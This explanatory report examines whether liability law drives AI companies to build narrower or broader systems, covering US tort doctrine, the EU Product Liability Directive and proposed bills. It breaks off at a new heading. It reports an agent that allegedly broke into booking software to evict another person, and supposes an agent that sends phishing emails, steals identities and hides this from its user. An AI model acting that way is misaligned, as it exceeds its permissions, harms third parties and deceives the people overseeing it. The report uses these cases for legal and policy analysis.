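# Whether legal and liability risk leads companies to build narrower or broader AI systems

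## What narrow and broad mean, and how legal risk reaches a design decision

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) incur it when a court holds them responsible for an injury, a death or a loss. By August 2026, OpenAI alone faced a dozen lawsuits that blame its chatbot, ChatGPT, for deaths, mental distress and other harm, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. The risk also affects companies that nobody has sued, because insurers charge for it or refuse to cover it, and company lawyers look for it before a product goes on sale.

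This pressure may influence what a company decides to offer. The company could sell a system for one job in one kind of setting, such as a program that looks for a single disease in a single kind of scan. Or it could sell a system that helps with almost anything and leaves the user to judge when to rely on it, as most chatbots do. A system's *scope* is the range of tasks and settings for which a company offers it, and it is narrow if these are few and broad if they are many. People disagree about whether legal risk narrows scope, broadens it, or hardly affects it.

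### Tasks, settings and autonomy

People who call an AI system narrow can mean that it does few things, works in few places, or does little without a human's approval. These properties are easy to confuse because one system may have all three.

The number of tasks an AI system can do depends partly on how developers train it. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two methods. Developers build a task-specific system by collecting examples of one task, labeled with the right answers, and training the system to reproduce them. Typical uses are credit scoring and tenant screening. Developers train a general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, without a particular task in mind. They hide words in large amounts of text and train the model to fill them in, and the resulting model can write children's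 stories, legal documents and computer code.

Companies can adapt a general-purpose model to one job by fine-tuning, a further round of training, but Wang and colleagues still count the result as general-purpose. A narrow product can therefore run on a general-purpose model. For example, a clinic's appointment assistant may run on a model that could also write poems, with only instructions and guardrails (technical limits that block things a system could otherwise do) keeping it to appointments. The assistant is still a narrow system because scope depends on what the maker offers.

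A system that performs few tasks can still work in many settings. Phone dictation only turns speech into text, but it does so in a kitchen, a courtroom or a moving car. Autonomy, the freedom to act without a human, varies separately from both the range of settings and the number of tasks. A car with Level 2 automation drives almost anywhere but needs a human to watch it constantly, while a driverless taxi needs no supervision but keeps to mapped areas. A lender can let a credit-scoring model reject applicants with no human involved, while a chatbot that will draft nearly anything may do nothing until someone types a request.

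An incident in Australia shows why the distinction between scope and autonomy matters. Axios reported that a user who wanted a place in a full fitness class left the matter to an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as producing text), which allegedly broke into the booking software and removed someone else to make room. Booking a class is a modest task, and the problem came from the agent's freedom to complete it by any available means. A rule requiring the user to approve each step might have prevented this without removing any of the agent's tasks. A company that adds such a rule after a lawsuit reduces the system's autonomy but not its scope, so the change is not evidence that liability narrows systems.

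### What an injured person has to prove

In the United States, claims over harm from AI mostly fall under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which state courts develop case by case. No federal statute sets a general rule for AI. Courts apply two basic standards. Under *negligence*, a company pays only for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, it pays for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care.

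*Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) describes how American courts have moved between these standards as products changed. In the nineteenth century, an injured person could generally sue only a seller with whom they had a contract. Early in the twentieth century, the court in *MacPherson v. Buick* let a driver who had bought from a dealer sue the car's manufacturer for negligence. In response to mass production, courts then adopted strict liability, at first mainly for manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its intended design, such as a bottle with a hairline crack that explodes and injures a customer. Customers could rarely prove what had gone wrong inside the factory, and the manufacturer could spread the loss through insurance or higher prices.

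Copies of a program are much alike, so a complaint about an AI product is usually about its design, not about a flaw in one copy, as with the cracked bottle. A *design defect* is a flaw in how a company designed a product, and most American courts look for one by weighing the design's risks against its usefulness. Some require the plaintiff to point to a safer design that was feasible and kept the benefits. This matters for scope because a plaintiff may argue that the safer design was the same chatbot without the function that did the harm. *Failure to warn* means that the maker did not tell users about a danger they could not easily see, and here courts mostly ask whether the maker's warnings were reasonable. Both tests are closer to negligence than to the rule for the cracked bottle, even where they are called strict liability.

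A company cannot always defend itself by saying it never intended the use that led to the harm. It may have to guard against *foreseeable misuse*, meaning use outside the product's purpose that it had reason to expect. Sharkey draws a similar lesson from the US Supreme Court case *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*. One manufacturer had sold a bare metal turbine, another firm later supplied parts that contained asbestos, and workers exposed to the asbestos sued the turbine's maker for failing to warn them. A majority of the justices held that the maker could be responsible for a danger that others had added, because it would often be better placed than the parts supplier to warn about the finished machine. Sharkey extends this reasoning to AI by analogy: a company that learns that customers are retraining its image generator to produce abusive pictures might have a duty to provide a warning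 or a safeguard.

Product liability also requires a product, which courts have traditionally distinguished from a service. They have reserved strict liability for products, partly to protect professionals such as doctors and architects, who are liable only for negligence or deliberate wrongs. Many courts have also expected a product to be a physical object. Software that gives advice fits poorly as either a product or a service. In 2024, Sharkey proposed that judges drop both tests and treat AI as a product because of the scale of harm it can do. Judges have since begun to rule on chatbots case by case, but whether AI in general counts as a product remains unsettled.

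It is unclear how much depends on whether courts treat a chatbot as a product. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law, judges who regard AI as socially useful will probably not hold its makers strictly liable. Plaintiffs would then have to show that a developer was careless in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and there is no settled standard of reasonable practice. But even when a court accepts that a chatbot is a product, it will usually assess whether the design was reasonable, so Calo's forecast and Sharkey's proposal differ less than their labels suggest. The plaintiff mainly benefits because the case then focuses on what is wrong with the product rather than on the developer's conduct, which outsiders can seldom see.

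### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

In the European Union, software is a product under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive. DataGuidance's *EU* points out that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers under one of the directive's recitals, which are explanatory notes that precede the binding articles. Manufacturers are liable regardless of fault, so an injured person does not have to show carelessness but must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt.

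The rules cover products first placed on the EU market or put into service there after 8 December 2026. (Before a correction in May 2026, the text said after 9 December.) A directive takes effect through national law, and every member state must bring its own law into line by 9 December 2026, according to Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*. Many will miss that deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's client alert from August, reports that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known public progress.

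Germany's parliament has since passed the implementing law, in October, according to Nicolas (2026), *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. That brings the total to at least four of the 27 states. It may be higher, because Dutch and Slovak bills were before parliament in August. Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), *Neue Produkthaftung*. If a state is late, an injured person can seldom rely on the directive itself against a private company, so the older national law usually applies. CMS's *Transposition Time* explains that Northern Ireland has the same deadline, although it is outside the EU. For UK law more widely, the consultation in the Law Commission's *Product liability* project is open until 14 January 2027.

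The definition of a defect matters most for scope. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider all the circumstances, including how the maker presents the product, how people can reasonably be expected to use it, and how any ability to keep learning after release affects it. Whether medical device law applies depends on a product's intended purpose, meaning the use the maker says or shows it is for, but intended purpose does not decide whether the directive applies. A contract also cannot exclude or limit liability towards the injured person. A disclaimer that a chatbot is not for medical advice therefore does not cancel the claim of someone injured by its advice. The disclaimer may still help the company, because it is part of how the product is presented and could lower the safety that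 users are entitled to expect. Courts have yet to decide how much it helps when everyone knows that people ask chatbots for medical advice.

The directive also applies to companies whose models are built into other companies' products. If a firm builds a symptom checker on another developer's general-purpose model, and a defect in the model makes the symptom checker defective, an injured patient can claim full compensation from either company. The two companies can then divide the cost between themselves. The model's developer is not liable if it proves that the defect lies in the design of the symptom checker or in instructions it received from the other firm. A developer that sells a broad model for others to narrow can therefore still face claims, but it has a defence that the maker of the finished product lacks. American law has no equally definite rule for AI. According to Axios, a court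 might have to divide responsibility among a model maker, a cloud provider, a company that customised the agent and the user who gave it a task.

Proof becomes easier for claimants. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company fails to comply, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in reasonably foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut each of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. Member states can remove this defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to do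 so.

The directive covers only death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, other than the product itself and property used only for professional purposes; and the loss or corruption of private data. Only natural persons can claim. Money that an AI agent loses in a bad transaction is not covered. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes how the bank JPMorgan leaves its AI agent's losses with the client, and the directive does not change that arrangement. So a company that sells financial agents under its own brand faces much less pressure from the directive than one that sells health advice, even if the two products are equally broad.

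Other losses remain under each country's ordinary law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right held that the AI Act, the EU's main statute on AI, was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

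### How the risk reaches a design decision

A court judgment usually comes long after the design decision that led to it, so legal risk can shape a product only if someone at the company considers it earlier. This happens through the damages the company expects to pay, through insurance, and through review by its own lawyers.

*Expected damages* are the likelihood of having to pay multiplied by the amount. Suppose that a chatbot function earns its maker $1 million a year and causes $3 million of harm. A filter would cost $500,000 a year and cut the harm to $1 million. Under negligence, the filter is a reasonable precaution because it prevents $2 million of harm for $500,000. A company that installs it owes nothing for the remaining harm and keeps $500,000 a year. Under strict liability, if every victim claims in full, the company must also pay for the remaining $1 million of harm. It would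 lose $500,000 a year even with the filter, so it does better to withdraw the function. If the function earned $10 million a year, the company would keep it and install the filter under either rule. The effect on scope therefore depends on the legal standard and on how much the riskier use earns.

A real company must estimate the harm before it can make this calculation, which is harder for a broad system. Developers can test a task-specific system on examples held back from training, because they know what kinds of input to expect and what the right answers are. Wang and colleagues explain that a general-purpose model has no such defined task to test against. Evaluators test general abilities such as reasoning instead, and the results are often only weakly related to performance on real tasks. A company that cannot quantify a risk may withdraw the uses that carry it. It may equally leave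 the risk out of its calculation, especially when those uses bring certain income and only a possibility of lawsuits.

Insurance turns an uncertain future payment into a present cost. If an insurer thinks a product is risky, it can raise the premium, limit the cover or refuse to insure it, even before anyone has been hurt. Any exclusion (a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy) leaves the company to bear that loss. Reed Smith advises companies to compare their product, cyber and professional policies with the new directive and to check the exclusions closely, since claims may now include lost data and psychological injury. But insurance affects scope only if the price or cover differs between narrow and broad systems. If an insurer charges the same for both, or excludes AI altogether, the company pays more or bears more risk but gains nothing by narrowing its product.

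Internal legal review is the most direct of these influences, because lawyers may see a product while engineers can still change it. They can ask the company to remove a function, run more tests, delay the launch or reword the terms of use. Such requests seldom become public. However, Reed Smith warns that in many EU states, communications with in-house counsel are not privileged, so a court can order the company to hand them over. A memo that describes a dangerous use and recommends leaving it in place could become a claimant's best evidence. This risk encourages companies to fix such problems, but also to write less down.

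Law firms' published advice gives some idea of what this review involves. Reed Smith sets out five priorities for the directive: mapping the company's exposure in each country, preparing for disclosure, revising contracts with suppliers and distributors, auditing security and updates, and reassessing insurance. None of these involves changing the number of uses a product is offered for. The list is weak evidence about AI because it is meant for makers of every kind of product and covers what lawyers recommend, not what their clients then do. Still, it shows that a company can do a lot about legal risk without changing a product's scope.

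There are three main positions on what companies do in practice. One is that liability narrows AI systems, because companies drop tasks and settings whose risks they cannot measure, insure or defend in court. Another is that liability broadens them, because a company that offers a general tool and promises no particular use can more easily leave responsibility with the user. A third is that liability mainly makes companies more cautious, so they still offer much the same range of uses but spend more on testing, warnings and guardrails.

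## The argument that liability makes firms build narrower systems

The reasoning comes from the economics of accidents. A company that must pay for any harm its precautions don't prevent will give up activities that earn less than the combined cost of the precautions and the remaining harm, as in the example of the chatbot filter. A chatbot that answers questions about medicines, contracts and cooking combines several activities in one product, and its maker might drop some of them if it had to pay for all the harm they caused.

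### Care level and activity level

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared the two liability rules purely as incentives in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). He left aside people's dislike of risk, the cost of running courts and the fairness of who ends up paying. By this measure, the better rule is the one that gives people more benefit from their activities after subtracting accident losses and the cost of preventing accidents.

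The harm a company causes depends on its *care level*, which is how carefully it does something, and its *activity level*, which is how much of it the company does, if any. Courts applying negligence look mainly at care. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* gives driving as an example. A court will ask whether a driver was speeding, but not whether the driver's mileage was worth the danger to other people, so someone who keeps to the speed limit on a nearly pointless trip will probably owe nothing after an accident. Drivers therefore have a reason to slow down but not to drive less. Under strict liability they would have to pay for accidents however carefully they drove, so they would also skip trips worth less to them than the expected harm.

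The same comparison works for one use of an AI system. Let *v* be what the use earns, *x* what the company spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident after that spending, and *h* the harm an accident does. Under strict liability, the company chooses the spending *x\** that minimizes *x + p(x)h*, and it offers the use only if *v* is larger than that minimum. Under negligence, suppose that courts also require *x\**. A company that spends this much owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it offers the use whenever *v* is larger than *x\**. The decisions differ only when *v* lies between *x\** and *x\* + p(x\*)h*, where the company offers the use under negligence but not under strict liability.

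Strict liability could reduce the activity level of a risky function without narrowing the system's scope. A company could charge more for the function, so that fewer people use it and each of them pays enough to cover the harm, while still offering the same range of tasks. Scope narrows only if the function would be unprofitable at any price, or if the company finds it simpler to remove it.

### An example with three uses

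Suppose a company sells an assistant with three uses, A, B and C. For each use, the company can spend $1 million a year on care, which halves that use's expected harm. The figures below are invented and in millions of dollars a year.

| | Use A | Use B | Use C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Expected harm without care | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Expected harm with care | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Profit with care, strict liability | 7 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
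| Profit with care, negligence | 9 | 5 | 3 |

Under strict liability, care is worth paying for in every use, because $1 million spent on it prevents at least $2 million of harm. Even with that care, C loses money, because it earns $4 million and costs $5.5 million. The company keeps A and B, drops C and makes $9.5 million.

Under negligence the company also takes care, because otherwise it would owe damages. It then pays nothing for the remaining harm, so it keeps all three uses and makes $17 million. The people the assistant injures bear $9 million of harm without compensation. Subtracting that harm leaves a total benefit to everyone of $8 million, compared with $9.5 million under strict liability. The $1.5 million difference is the loss on C, which the company would bear under strict liability but the victims bear under negligence.

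But if a judge found it careless to offer C at all, because C does more harm than good even with precautions, the company would have to pay for C's harm under negligence too, and would drop it. The court would in effect be treating the company's choice of activity as a question of care. Whether negligence narrows AI systems therefore depends partly on whether judges will consider removing a function a reasonable precaution.

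Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for AI developers, expects courts in negligence cases to check whether a developer followed well-established safety practices, but not whether it was reasonable to build a system with those features in the first place. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he compares this to the case of an SUV driver who hits a pedestrian. A court would consider whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether a lighter car would have been safer for others or whether the trip was worth the risk. If Weil is right, a company that offers a very broad system with the usual safeguards faces little risk of negligence liability, even if the system still causes a lot of harm.

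### Proposals to make broad systems more expensive

Weil proposes that developers pay the full social cost of their systems, so that they keep adding precautions until the next one would cost more than the harm it would prevent. Weil is most concerned about third parties, such as someone whose bank account is emptied by another person's AI agent. Unlike dissatisfied users, third parties cannot influence the developer by switching to a competitor. Weil also thinks liability suits a field in which experts disagree about the danger, because lawmakers do not have to determine the size of a risk before anyone acts on it. A company that believes its system is safe can release it and pay for the harm if it is wrong.

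Narrower scope is only one possible response to such a rule. Weil's list includes changes to a system's basic architecture, research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), and more testing before a company releases a model or uses it internally. Most of these would make a broad system safer without making it narrower.

Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, would make developers liable in a more limited set of cases. Weil gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides this well enough that even a careful user would not notice. Under current law, the victims must identify a specific precaution that the developer should have taken, and there may not be one. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the victims showed that the agent's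 conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended or could have foreseen it. Some torts require a state of mind, such as an intention to deceive. The bill lets a court presume one wherever it would infer one from the same conduct by a human, though the developer can try to rebut that presumption.

The bill penalises harmful actions an agent takes on its own initiative more than it penalises breadth. A developer could reduce its exposure by requiring the user's approval before the agent sends emails or opens accounts, or by no longer letting the agent start businesses. The bill gives the developer no particular reason to cut the agent's scope rather than its autonomy.

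Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, proposes using liability to help steer developers away from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that these systems pose the greatest danger. They would be subject to strict liability, while weaker or narrower systems would have safe harbours, meaning conditions under which a company escapes the stricter rule.

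A safe harbour gives a company a stronger reason to narrow its product than strict liability alone does. Suppose a product with uses A and B counts as general and falls under strict liability, while a product with A alone qualifies for the safe harbour and faces only negligence liability. With the figures above, the company makes $9.5 million from the broader product and $9 million from the narrower one, so it keeps B. If B earned $5 million instead of $6 million, the broader product would make $8.5 million and the company would drop B, even though B would still be worth more than the combined cost of its care and harm. A safe harbour can therefore lead companies to remove useful functions as well as harmful ones. It also leaves people harmed by A without compensation for accidents that reasonable care did not prevent. Since Aguirre's danger zone requires all three properties, a developer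 might leave it by limiting autonomy without making its system less general.

Aguirre's organization, the Future of Life Institute, called for strict liability for general-purpose AI systems in its recommendations on the European Commission's abandoned AI liability directive, arguing that victims would struggle to obtain the evidence they needed under a fault-based rule. In July 2026, it published a model bill for American states that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm from frontier models, the most advanced ones (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. According to the institute's summary, the bill would also void contracts that make other companies cover the developer's losses, and it would bar forced arbitration and liability waivers. It would leave everyday harm, such as bad advice about a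 medicine, to existing law, so it would give developers a reason to drop only those uses that could contribute to a catastrophe.

### Liability bills in Congress

Making AI developers liable has support from both parties in the United States. *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary told a House committee in September 2026 that the best way to ensure safety was to hold AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate". The most detailed bill comes from Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. They introduced it on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee, according to Longterm Wiki's *S.2937*. Senators Peter Welch and Angus King joined as cosponsors in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk. The bill has not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends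 in early January 2027 unless it passes before then.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. A claimant could win by showing that the developer designed the system carelessly, gave inadequate warnings or broke an express promise. The developer would also be strictly liable, even if it had taken all possible care, for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Unlike the EU directive, the bill also covers financial losses.

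The bill's strict liability differs from the rule in the three-use example because the claimant must prove a defect. If a court found C reasonably safe, the company would owe nothing for C's remaining harm and would keep C. But some clauses could make a broad system riskier to sell than a narrow one. The bill counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a product's design, and a developer is more likely to miss these in a model with no defined task. A claimant who alleges careless design must normally point to a reasonable alternative, which could again be the same assistant without the harmful function. The claimant doesn't need to offer an alternative if the design is "manifestly unreasonable".

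The bill would also make it harder for a developer to pass responsibility to the businesses that deploy its model. A deployer (a company or person that uses the system or operates it for others) would be liable as a developer if it made a substantial unauthorised change to the system or deliberately misused it. A use that the developer intended would not count as either. If the developer did not specify an intended use, courts would infer one from the market it targets and how it distributes the product. A company that sells a model to all customers for any purpose would therefore struggle to argue that a hospital had misused it by asking medical questions. Naming a few intended uses would reduce the company's risk, but it would still be liable for foreseeable misuse. Terms and conditions that waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable.

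House lawmakers are at an earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), focused on safety frameworks, incident reporting and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. A discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment, followed within about two weeks. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Maloy is its only Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

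That clause, like Rhode Island's bill, is about what a model does on its own initiative. It would affect an agent that can spend money or enter other companies' systems more than a chatbot that only produces text, even if the chatbot covers far more subjects. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), another House Democrat, Lori Trahan, has drafted a CLAIM Act, also aimed at harm by agents, that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The House proposals therefore support the prediction that liability will limit autonomy more than the prediction that it will limit scope.

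### Whether companies would pay the full cost

Strict liability removes use C only if the company expects to pay for nearly all the harm that C does. American courts rarely impose a rule that strict, but they do apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) lists the factors that courts consider, including the size of the risk, how far reasonable care would reduce it, the activity's value to society and how common it is. Few companies develop frontier models, and the potential harm is unusually large, so developing them could conceivably qualify. But the paper notes that judges are reluctant to classify more activities as abnormally dangerous, and usually decline to apply this form of strict liability to a manufacturer once a dangerous object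 has left its control.

In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), Shavell argues that courts should stop requiring an activity to be uncommon before they impose strict liability. The requirement is hard to apply to AI because developing a large model is rare but using a chatbot is common. A court that treated use as the relevant activity would probably refuse strict liability for the most widely used products. Even if courts dropped the requirement, they would still have to find that the activity remained highly dangerous after reasonable care, which would be difficult to show for most of what a chatbot does.

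American courts mostly ask whether a product's design was reasonable, so Shavell's theory gives little reason to expect narrower chatbots under current law. Under the theory, a developer would take care and keep use C, like the company under negligence in the example. The EU directive imposes strict liability, but a claimant must still prove a defect, so it changes this prediction less than it might seem. Better tests of the theory come from companies that faced or accepted wider responsibility, such as suppliers of materials for medical implants, or Mercedes when it offered a Level 3 car.

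A company also cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose that C's expected harm of $9 million a year comes from a 1% chance of a disaster that costs $900 million, and that care halves the chance. A company worth $300 million can lose only that much, so after taking care it expects to pay $1.5 million a year instead of $4.5 million. C now makes a profit of $1.5 million, so the company keeps C. A company worth $100 million would not take care, because the precautions would cost $1 million and reduce its expected payments by only $0.5 million. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" liability unfair.

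To address this problem, Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, in cases where a smaller accident shows that the developer was running a risk too large to insure. In the example of the $300 million company, $3 million of C's expected annual harm would go unpaid after the company took precautions. If the same fault also had a 10% chance each year of causing a minor accident, punitive damages of $30 million for that accident would add $3 million to the company's expected annual costs. C would again lose $1.5 million a year, and the company would drop it. However, a court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that had not happened. The remedy also fails if the disaster comes without a smaller accident first.

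Compulsory insurance is another possible answer. In 1957, Congress set up a system of liability and mandatory insurance for civilian nuclear power, and van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that AI developers might have to buy insurance for damages they could not pay themselves. However, insurers normally cap what they will pay, and they may be unable to price an unprecedented catastrophe. For such risks, van der Merwe and colleagues think regulators should require precautions in advance.

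Victims who could collect from a company may still be unable to prove that it caused their loss. If a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company built it. If only some victims succeed, the company pays for only part of the harm. Use C earns $4 million and needs $1 million of care, which leaves $3 million to pay for $4.5 million of harm. If victims recover less than two-thirds of that harm, the company makes more money by keeping C. It would still take care with all three uses as long as victims recovered more than half, so enforcement can be too weak to narrow the system but still strong enough to make the company take care.

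Claims may also be harder to prove against a broad system than a narrow one. A hospital that uses a program to read one kind of scan knows which company made the program and can compare its answer with the correct one. A general-purpose model may cause harm indirectly, through another company's app and a user's own decisions. If this makes claims harder to prove, liability would fall more reliably on narrow products and could even favour broad ones. But chatbots and agents often keep records of what they wrote and did, which makes some cases easier to prove. The AI LEAD Act would also help by letting courts infer a defect, without proof of the specific flaw, from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause.

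A company's own estimate of the risk matters as much as what courts would award. If a rival believed that C's expected harm was $5 million rather than $9 million, it would expect to make half a million dollars from C after paying for care, and would offer C. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often whoever most overestimates the prize. The companies that release the most could be those that most underestimate the danger. Strict liability would then narrow the products of cautious companies and leave the riskiest uses to optimistic ones, at least until they were sued.

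A company may also drop a use that society would want to keep. The example treats C's earnings as its whole value, but users often gain more from a product than they pay for it. If C were worth another $3 million to users and the people they help, its total value would be $7 million and its total cost $5.5 million. The company would still withdraw C, because it would lose $1.5 million by keeping it. Weil replies that concerns about innovation are overstated, because if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will have strong reasons to invest in it even if they pay for the harm. That may be true of AI as a whole, but it is less convincing for a single use such as free medical advice, which can be worth a great deal to people who cannot see a doctor but earn the company almost nothing. Van der Merwe and colleagues think the danger of losing such uses is greater under strict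 liability than under negligence, which Ramakrishnan has defended elsewhere.

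## The argument that liability makes firms build broader systems

The prediction that liability narrows AI systems assumes that a company is equally liable for harm from a particular use whether it sells a product for that use alone or an assistant that can do a thousand things. If courts impose less liability for the same harm when the product is general, companies gain by selling broad systems and saying little about what they are for. The law could favour general products in three ways, and there is also a technical reason to keep a system broad.

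### A stated purpose makes harm foreseeable

A company that sells a program for finding tumours in chest scans knows that if the program fails, some patients will go untreated. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that the maker of a tool with one narrow purpose, such as medical diagnosis, can foresee more of the harm it may do and so has a clearer duty to prevent it. Wang and colleagues point out that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee many of its eventual uses. Most liability covers only harm that a company could foresee, and courts have been reluctant to hold the makers of general tools responsible for what customers do with them; telephone makers, for example, are not held liable for crimes that people arrange by phone.

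A stated purpose also gives an injured person a standard to judge the product by. A patient can compare the scan program's results with the accuracy its maker advertised. General-purpose AI has no settled standard of correctness, according to *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, so someone wrongly reassured by a chatbot about a cough must first establish what a good answer would have been.

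The maker of the scan program cannot sensibly tell hospitals not to rely on it for scans, but a chatbot company can give such a warning about every subject. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) compared the terms of six chatbot services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All six made users, not the provider, liable for the chatbot's output. Such terms are evidence of what companies want, but courts may not enforce them, and they offer little protection against claims by an injured outsider who never agreed to them. The incentive to avoid stating a purpose is strongest in medicine, where the stated purpose decides whether medical device law applies to a product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Health.

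### Responsibility moves to the person who chose the use

When a product has no set use, the person who chose the use is the obvious one to blame. Mukherjee and Chang expect that if someone uses ChatGPT to draft a contract that contains errors, a court will probably hold the user responsible, as it would if the user had written the contract in a word processor.

Professionals are even more exposed because they have duties of their own. As Yao recounts in *Acting with AI* (2026), lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the court found that they had abandoned their role as gatekeepers. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), whoever signs a court filing is responsible for its contents, whichever tool produced the draft, and courts have no settled doctrine on whether the tool's maker is liable too.

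When a lawyer, doctor or engineer uses a general AI tool, their judgment comes between the developer and the injured client, as a driver's does in a car with Level 2 automation. But this protection depends on a human making the final decision, so it gives firms a reason to limit autonomy as well as to broaden scope. A narrow program that only advises a radiologist also gives its developer some of this protection. The developer of a general tool has the further advantage of never having recommended it for the task.

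### Suppliers of parts with many uses

American courts have long protected companies that supply parts or raw materials with many uses from liability. Mansfield (1995), in *Reflections on Current Limits on Component and Raw Material Supplier Liability*, drew a general rule from the courts' decisions. If a sound part is dangerous only in some of the products that contain it, the maker of the finished product is responsible for that danger rather than the supplier, even if the supplier could have foreseen it.

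In *Childress v. Gresen Manufacturing*, a man whose legs were caught in a log-splitter sued the supplier of a valve that let the machine start a new cycle by itself. The supplier won because the valve was not dangerous on its own and had not caused this problem in forklifts. In *Crossfield v. Quality Control Equipment*, a woman caught her hand in the chain of a machine for cleaning pig intestines. The chain's supplier knew of the danger and had redesigned the machine to remove it, but the appeals court overturned a jury verdict against the supplier. The maker of a part with only one use gets no such protection. In *Fleck v. KDI Sylvan Pools*, a man was paralysed after diving into a pool whose replacement liner had no depth markers, and the court upheld the verdict against the liner's manufacturer because a pool liner has only one purpose.

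Mansfield justifies the difference by the cost of gathering information. A supplier whose valve goes into hundreds of machines would have to study each of them to write useful warnings, and the expense could make the valve not worth selling. Mansfield was not neutral, having represented the chemical company DuPont in lawsuits over raw materials for a medical implant, but the article cites dozens of decisions that fit the rule.

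A developer that sells access to a general-purpose model resembles the valve supplier, while one that trains a special version to write a single hospital's discharge notes is closer to the pool liner manufacturer. By this analogy, a developer faces the least liability risk if it sells the same model to everyone and stays out of its customers' design work.

An early ruling on AI partly supports the analogy. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app, killed himself. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied a newer version of the rule, under which a component supplier is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in building it into the product and this made the product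 defective. The judge reasoned that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and provided computing services tailored to the company's needs, so the judge let the claim against Google proceed. Google denied having made the app "or any component part of it", according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit* (2025). The ruling establishes what a plaintiff must allege but makes no finding about what Google did, because the judge had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true.

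The rule fits AI imperfectly. It protects suppliers only from dangers specific to certain uses, but a language model can invent facts in any use. A valve remains a separate part inside a log-splitter, but Wang and colleagues explain that fine-tuning changes the model itself, so a court may be unable to separate the component from the finished product. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can also learn what customers do with it far more easily than a valve supplier could. The rule does not protect a company that sells its own chatbot directly to the public, because that chatbot is a finished product.

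### Removing one use from a general-purpose model

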